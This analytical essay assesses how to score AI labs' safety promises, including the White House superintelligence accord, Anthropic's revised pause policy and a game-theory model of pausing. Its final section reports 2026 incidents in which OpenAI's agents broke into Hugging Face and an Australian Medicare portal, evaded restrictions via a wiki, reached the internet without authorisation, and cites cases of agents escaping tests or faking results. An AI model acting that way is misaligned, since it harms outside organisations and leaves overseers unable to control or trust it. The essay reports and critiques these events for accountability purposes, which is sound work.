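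Companies also grade themselves, usually more generously than outside scorers do. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they gave points only for sharing information beyond what a company had made public. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the action it has taken. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to dispute, though it does not prove compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a similar report, for example six months after signing.

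### The record on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments contained one easily checked promise, that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta met the deadline. xAI published a draft, said it would finish the document within three months, and released the final version in August 2025.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed them. These include companies that signed later, such as Nvidia, so the figure does not mean that 12 of the 16 original signatories kept their promise.

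The harder promises concerned what the frameworks would contain. Companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. A scorer can easily check that a document exists, but has to judge whether a threshold is precise enough to stop a company from developing or deploying a model.

The framework evaluation tried to measure this with 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Under these criteria, a framework that links a measurable danger to a measurable safeguard would score far higher than one that only promises to "apply appropriate safeguards". As a hypothetical example, a lab might promise that if a model passes half of a set of tests on making biological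 weapons, it won't release the model until its filters stop 99.9% of dangerous requests.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps, including a pause in development, which would let a company continue without breaking its commitment.

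The evaluation's standards are demanding, so its results need some allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, whereas aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. The evaluation also measures whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good the commitment is or whether staff follow it. A lab that wrote an excellent policy and ignored it would therefore outscore one with careful engineers and a short policy.

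The 65 criteria do not all count equally, and such weights can change a ranking. In Wang and colleagues' results, Google scores higher than Microsoft (77% to 73%) when each of the 30 indicators counts equally, but Microsoft scores higher (74% to 72%) when each of the eight commitments counts equally, however many indicators it has.

The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking this promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google's score depends on whether the scorer requires a report at launch or accepts a later one.

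### Where the rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that relies more openly on judgement. For the July 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, ranging from present harms to plans for controlling much more capable systems. The evidence came from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then graded the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C.

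| | Wang and colleagues | Framework evaluation | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a good result | Public evidence that a company did what it promised in 2023 | Specific, measurable rules in a written policy | Safety practices that convince a panel of experts |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | The frameworks themselves | Public information and companies' answers to questions |
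| Best result | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic and OpenAI, C+ in December 2025 |

OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% do not show which company is safer, because the two scales measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, while the framework evaluation compared companies with industries that have managed lethal risks for decades.

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders under each method, and that agreement is more informative than any single score. Meta's results vary more. It came joint fifth of 16 in the White House ranking but received the same grade as xAI in the index. Part of the reason is probably that the White House ranking included several companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, that are not mainly developers of frontier models and were among the ten that scored below Meta. The index also covers preparations for much more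 capable AI, which the 2023 promises barely addressed.

xAI has no score at all from Wang and colleagues because it did not sign the 2023 commitments. A company that promises nothing cannot break a promise, so a blank in such a ranking is a reason to look elsewhere for evidence and not a sign of good conduct. The expert panel can grade a lab whether or not it has signed anything. But another panel might grade it differently, and readers cannot easily recalculate the result, as they can with 30 ones and zeros.

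### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed voluntary commitments in 2023, were not among the signatories.

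The companies made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length.

- **Internal controls:** Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
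- **Internal checking:** A team inside the company will make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **Outside assessment:** An independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of directors will receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

This is a better basis for scoring than the promises of 2023, because it is clear whether a company has a board committee for this purpose but not when it has done enough to "protect children". The accord also addresses the agency problem by giving directors information from people other than the chief executive.

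Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, compared it to a constitution. Courts can usually enforce a constitution, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing the accord. The accord's text does mention that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

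Trump defended the accord's approach by saying that the models were so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg also supported the accord, but made the more modest and defensible claim that it was a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center answered that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

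A moral obligation can still have some effect. Six executives have signed a short public text, and their staff, customers and shareholders can hold them to it, but only if those groups can tell when a company has broken it.

### Indicators for the outside assessor

The third commitment is worth testing because the public depends on it to learn whether the other controls work. The signatories agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection were "operating as intended". A scorer could split this into six indicators.

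| Wording | Yes-or-no question | What the wording leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| "partner with" | Has the company signed a contract with a named assessor? | How long it must last and which models it must cover |
| "independent" | Is the assessor free of other business with the company, and did it stay out of designing the controls? | How much other business is too much |
| "auditor or evaluator" | Is the assessor qualified for this work? | Whether someone must test the models or only inspect the company's procedures |
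| "carry out independent assessments" | Has the assessor completed at least one? | How often, and whether before or after a release |
| "controls, monitoring, and detection" | Did the assessment cover all three? | What access the assessor gets |
| "operating as intended" | Did the assessor use a written standard? | Who sets the standard |

Desai (2026) identifies several of these gaps in *Schellman CEO*. In one example, a firm agrees to examine only a narrow part of a lab's controls, and customers mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it is assessing its own work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules about who may carry them out could bring it business. Her criticism is still sound, and she proposes inexpensive remedies, such as making assessors disclose their commercial ties before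 they begin.

The accord's biggest weakness may be the words "as intended". Suppose a lab designs a filter to block 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons. An assessor who finds that it blocks 60% can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even though the other 40% get through. An assessor can protect the public only if the standard is high enough, and the accord lets the companies set the standard.

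The indicators omit publication because the signatories did not promise it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a lab that had commissioned an excellent but confidential audit would then score zero. Labs could solve most of this problem by publishing the evaluator's name, the scope of the work and the date it finished, none of which would help an attacker.

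Work that a lab has already commissioned may satisfy only some of the indicators. Before signing the accord, OpenAI had asked METR to examine the Hugging Face break-in, but an inquiry into one incident does not assess all the company's controls. Embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, come closer to doing so if their contracts let them test the controls.

### Compliance by December 2026

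The accord originally had no deadlines, but officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
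| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Neither Stan's article of 6 December nor The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that any company had completed a step. With the first deadline more than three weeks away, a fair scorer would record "not yet due" rather than zero.

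OpenAI and Anthropic started closer to meeting the fourth commitment than other labs, because both already had board safety committees. Whether a committee counts depends on what "independent" means. At SpaceX, for example, committee members would owe their seats to Musk even if none of them were managers.

The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but they set when the work must start more firmly than when it must end. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start up to a month before the companies need to have the minimum standards that an auditor would normally check against.

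The board committees may have little to review at their first meeting, because the standards are due the same day and the auditors may not have reported by then. According to Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), Zuckerberg said boards would independently review the auditors' reports. The White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post is weaker. Under it, the companies "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee does not meet until March could still say it had aimed for January.

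## Judging whether a safety promise will hold under competition

A compliance score describes what a lab did when its promises were fairly easy to keep, so it gives little idea of what the lab will do when keeping a promise means letting a rival get ahead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to think about this.

### Two labs and a promise to pause

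Suppose two labs each promise to pause training if their models become too dangerous. The invented numbers below stand for everything one lab cares about, including profit and safety.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its promise | 3 | 1 |
| Lab breaks its promise | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two competing labs have each promised to pause, with the outcomes for each lab scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If its rival pauses, a lab gets 3 for pausing too and 4 for carrying on. If its rival carries on, it gets 1 for pausing and 2 for carrying on. Each lab gains 1 by breaking the promise, whatever its rival does, so both break it and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone fails because it doesn't change what either lab gains by breaking it.

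A penalty does change the payoffs. Suppose a lab that breaks its promise is caught with probability q and then pays a fine F. The average fine is qF, so keeping the promise is the better choice when qF is greater than 1. If q is 0.25, F must exceed 4, which would cancel the best payoff in the table. An inspector who raises q to 0.8 lowers the necessary fine to just over 1.25. The penalty could also be resignations or lost customers.

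Labs also face each other repeatedly, which can help them keep their promises. If each lab pauses only when the other has paused in every earlier round, a lab that breaks its promise gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round. This deters a lab that values each round at least half as much as the one before. But a lab may expect the first company with self-improving AI to take a permanent lead, in which case later rounds hardly matter to it.

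Now suppose that both labs think a race could end in catastrophe, so pausing together is worth 5 to each of them instead of 3. A lab that knows its rival will pause gets 5 by pausing and only 4 by carrying on. If the rival carries on, pausing alone is still the worse choice, by 1 to 2. A lab that puts the chance of its rival pausing at p can compare the two:

Keeping: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Breaking: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

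A lab does better by keeping its promise to pause if the other lab is more than 50% likely to keep its own. So each lab will keep its promise, even without a fine for breaking it, if it can verify that the other is doing the same. The rival's word is not enough, because a lab that secretly plans to carry on also gains from persuading the other to pause. It is harder to be confident that every rival will pause when there are more of them. If a lab needs four others to pause and thinks each is 80% likely to, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

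### Which game the labs are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. But that risk exists in both games, which differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

Lab leaders mostly talk as if they were in the second game. Altman said in July 2026 that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", and lab employees asked Washington in their "pacing the frontier" petition to support an international framework for it. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers also backed Amodei's call to slow down that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic the same month after three years there and at OpenAI, described something closer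 to the first game. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

A lab in the first game would also like its rivals to slow down, so speeches in favor of a slowdown do not settle the question. Nobody has yet offered the labs a joint pause that each could verify. Until somebody does, the better evidence is what the labs have promised in writing to do if a rival is careless.

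### Anthropic's revised pause

In the first version of its safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next safety level.

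Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
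|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a pause or delay | A model outgrows the safeguards that are ready | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, and Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
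| A careless rival is close behind | Pause, with an exception from October 2024 | No commitment to delay |

The exception allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic now writes that it had ignored what other developers did, which makes the old promise sound more absolute than it was.

The new policy fits the second game well, since Anthropic will match careful rivals but does not promise to wait for careless ones. But the conditions for a delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Any doubt about a rival therefore counts against a delay. Commercial pressure is also greatest, and the public most needs a promise to hold, when a careless rival is close behind.

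Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. One was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Another reason was that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

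The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, the research organisation RAND had said that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic writes that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful lab will lose its ability to do useful safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus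 knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens and has his crew tie him up with ropes, which would have been useless if he could have untied them when he heard the singing.

The argument is plausible for a year-long pause but weaker for a short one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed GPT-6 Astra without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it remained one of the leading labs.

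Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision on a model. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers create anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a say in the kind of decision most likely to weaken Anthropic's standards.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

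OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no provision for careless rivals. The 2025 version added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done before relaxing its own safeguards. The reason for relaxing them is that strict filters on one model do little good if a criminal can use an equally capable model without them.

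Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stop 90. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91 and still be more protective than the rival, as the clause requires, but nine requests would get through instead of one. If most criminals had already moved to the rival, the extra harm might be small. But every other lab could reason the same way, and the industry's standard would drift towards that of its least careful member. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could allow labs to collectively weaken their safeguards in this way.

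The clause's best feature is that it requires OpenAI to announce the change, because staff, customers and governments would learn that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards and could ask for its evidence about the rival. They would still have to rely on OpenAI to judge whether the overall risk had increased.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests. Later reports put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%.

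The two percentages are far apart, but they may not measure the same thing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge would then come to 20 units over four years, or five a year if the company spread them evenly. If OpenAI's total use grew to 300 units in the following year, five units would be 1.7% of it. A team with that share could have been receiving what the company had promised.

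That reading favours OpenAI, since the refused requests suggest the team did not get even this much. The company could also argue that safety work elsewhere counted towards the pledge. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept the pledge, because it had published neither a yearly schedule nor a way to count the computing power.

This promise was also unusually exposed to competition, because labs compete for computing power every day and any chip the team used was unavailable for training the next product. Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its chips, so q, the chance of detection, was close to zero. In the first game, if q were 2%, the fine would have to be more than 50 to outweigh a gain of 1.

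### The charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

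The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they are unlikely to agree on a remedy. Some also had ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI on safety in 2025.

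*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the three charges the centre made in its announcement. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it. Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share filing supports this charge. He found that self-improvement was the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

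The statement's second charge is that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its commitment in the February revision. Anthropic did weaken it, but "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new text with a long explanation. The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Whatever the company did earlier, Amodei now wants a federal law that lets states go further and does not reduce companies' liability for harm.

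Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives Anthropic's defence. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to slow the leading companies together and to set speed limits that prevent full self-improvement. In the meantime, he argues, a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

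There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety practices influence its competitors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But a rival can copy a published framework without falling behind, while a lab that pauses loses the most ground when no other lab does. If Anthropic's good practices encourage its competitors to adopt similar ones, its retreat from a commitment to pause also gives them an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages labs to loosen them again.

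In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even its best practices inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but says the effect is weaker.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, does not claim to know whether a more careful company is right to join the race. But he writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company that joins because it cannot stop the others has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. Amodei's proposed legislation is an attempt to do that, so the fairest test of Amodei's case is how much Anthropic will spend or give up to get such a law passed.

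### Broken promise or honest updating

Companies should revise their safety policies as they learn more. A lab would not make anyone safer by continuing to run a useless test because it had promised to in 2023. Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and it changed the policy openly, under its own rules, before the situation it feared had arisen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute nevertheless saw the revision as the end of a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself.

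It helps to separate the reasons that were new in 2026 from those that anyone could have foreseen in 2023. Anthropic could not easily have known how inconclusive its biological tests would be, but it knew that it had competitors. By its own account, it had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the most demanding requirements applied. The original promise relied partly on this happening, and the company could have written that condition into it.

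Anthropic therefore did not break its promise in the ordinary sense, but the promise still failed as a commitment. A recruit who joined because the company had promised to pause even if its competitors did not lost that assurance, whether Anthropic broke the rule or repealed it. An open revision is still much better than what happened to OpenAI's computing pledge, because critics can compare the old and new texts and respond to the company's reasons.

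### Signs of a durable promise

A durable promise needs a precise trigger, so that people can tell when it applies. A phrase such as "if the risk becomes unacceptable" lets a lab decide what is acceptable after it has seen the model. Amodei writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but the trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe.

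A safety promise also needs to name who decides the cases it doesn't cover, because no policy can anticipate every case. Oliver Hart, an economist who signed the statement against Anthropic, shared a Nobel prize for work on contracts that have the same problem. Anthropic does well here because it names two people and requires wider approval for arguments based on rivals.

Third, the promise should be hard to change. A lab that can quickly amend its policy has no reason to break it, so any fine for breaking it, including one under California law, has little effect. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it. It issued three more versions in the three months after version 3.0, according to its own list. Some of those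 changes strengthened the policy, so a lab should be able to tighten its rules quickly. Weakening them could require the trust's consent and 90 days' public notice, which would give employees and governments time to object.

The last sign is an outside check. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot delay a model. Outside checks still make a broken promise easier to detect. In the second game, an evaluator with access to several labs could also tell each of them whether the others had paused, without revealing their secrets.

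## Checking what a lab tells outsiders after something goes wrong

When a lab's model does damage outside the company, the lab holds most of the evidence. It has the model's logs, it knows which employees saw warnings, and its executives decide how much to publish. Anyone reading an incident report needs to find out who discovered the incident, when the lab learned of it, when it told those affected, when it told the public, and what it left out.

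The delay before a lab notices an incident is worth calculating separately from the delay between noticing it and warning those affected, because the two have different causes. A lab that takes two months to notice an incident has poor monitoring, but if it notices at once and then takes two months to warn the owner of a damaged website, either somebody decided to wait or nobody was responsible for deciding.

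### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents acted against a series of outside systems during training and testing.

| Incident | Activity | OpenAI knew | OpenAI told those affected | The public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| German-language wiki | From May | Weeks or months before September | Unclear | 4 September from outside researchers; 5 September from OpenAI |
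| Australian Medicare statistics site | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September from the Australian government |
| US government sites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 25 September from OpenAI and Transluce, an evaluator |
| More than 100 organisations | Various dates | Various dates | By 26 September | About 1 October from OpenAI |

Most of the Hugging Face dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct the Australian case in local time. Only these two cases have enough dates to calculate each delay.

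| Delay | Hugging Face | Australian site |
|---|---|---|
| From the first break-in to OpenAI knowing | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI knowing to telling those affected | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From OpenAI knowing to the public hearing | 1 day | At least 43 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). It lasted 83 days in Australian time, or 84 counting from the American date of the breach. OpenAI had a record of the breach internally for about a third of that time. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman in early September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

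The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed its warning to a public tip-off inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. Staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. They first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September. The prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. A phone call from OpenAI to the national cybersecurity authorities would probably have saved most of that time.

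The activity on the wiki began in May, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), so 97 to 127 days passed before OpenAI acknowledged it. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by agents. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting the pages in June and the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, while Nolan writes that it reportedly knew about the wiki for months.

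The American cases seem less serious. OpenAI said its agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and used Census Bureau data. It said it had found no sign of a compromise. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack a Department of Education site. The department found no evidence of impact.

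TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations had been sent notices by 26 September. One notice concerned a second Australian government target. OpenAI says that a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident, so the total is not a count of break-ins. It shows that the problem is widespread, but not how many of the cases did any harm.

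### Who found the incidents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Outsiders also exposed the wiki case, and within days researchers found at least a dozen more affected sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026).

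OpenAI deserves more credit for the Australian case. Its staff found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs, nearly two months after an intrusion that Services Australia had not noticed. Without that review, the agency might never have found out. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data. Most of the 100 notices presumably resulted from it.

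Ranking labs by the number of incidents they disclose is risky, because a lab that searches its logs thoroughly will look worse than one that never opens them. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results by the time it called for better investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's competitors therefore have reason to search their own logs.

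### What it means for a lab to know

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Other employees had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

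A second alert followed on 5 July. Staff took the affected system offline and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling this alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A chief executive can withhold information from a lab's directors, but here the information seems to have stopped at a much lower level.

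OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders can check this admission only because the company published the dates. An incident report should give both the date an employee first saw the behaviour and the date senior staff understood it. Otherwise, a lab with poor internal communication can truthfully report that it acted as soon as it knew.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and Koch and his co-authors criticize it for this. But OpenAI did not know at the time of the announcement that it was responsible. Once it knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. OpenAI deserves more criticism for failing to notice in July what its own agents were doing.

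### OpenAI's reasons for the delays

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI explained the Australian delay by saying it meant to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies in full. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier. Waiting for details makes some sense, because a vague warning can send an agency's staff searching through the wrong systems, and a mistaken one can lead them to blame the wrong agent. But the email OpenAI eventually sent had only five paragraphs, and it could have sent a shorter one in August with an offer to say more later.

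OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face (2026) described its findings as preliminary, and the company added to them a week later. It also clarified that the more capable of the two models involved, which it had called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Early statements will contain imprecise wording like this, and a lab can correct it if it dates each change.

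The volume of material is another reason for delay. OpenAI told IT Pro that it was reviewing cases according to the kind and severity of their impact on others (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Together, these explain why it might take months to find a minor case, but not why OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording a case that involved a government health agency.

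OpenAI explained that it had handled the wiki case as a research matter, whereas Hugging Face was a security incident. The distinction may have been useful inside the company, since different teams fix a model's behaviour and a breached server, but it means little to someone whose website agents have filled with thousands of messages. If the label determines whether outsiders hear about an incident, the lab can avoid disclosure by choosing the milder label.

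OpenAI accepted that its rules were inadequate. On 5 September it called for more transparency about such incidents, Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" and promised a framework within weeks. Altman later said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

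A workable standard would separate the private warning from the public announcement. The lab could warn an affected organisation within three days of identifying it, even if the investigation had hardly begun, and then agree a publication date with it. The two sides need to discuss the date because, according to the Australian documents, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The standard should also set a final deadline, so that neither side can postpone publication indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

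### What the Hugging Face report left out

OpenAI's technical report runs to 37 pages and includes a detailed timeline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents and that its report contained no code. Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems four weeks earlier. Outsiders need the instructions to judge how far the agents departed from them.

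The report also refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1", so outsiders cannot ask it whether OpenAI's account is accurate. A company may reasonably want to avoid publicity for an incident it did not cause, but a lab could ask each affected organisation for permission to name it and then publish how many refused.

### Incidents in Anthropic's share filing

Anthropic also disclosed incidents involving its models in the S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a share filing, so the company's lawyers have a stronger reason to check its wording than they would for a blog post. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger from AI quite a lot and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

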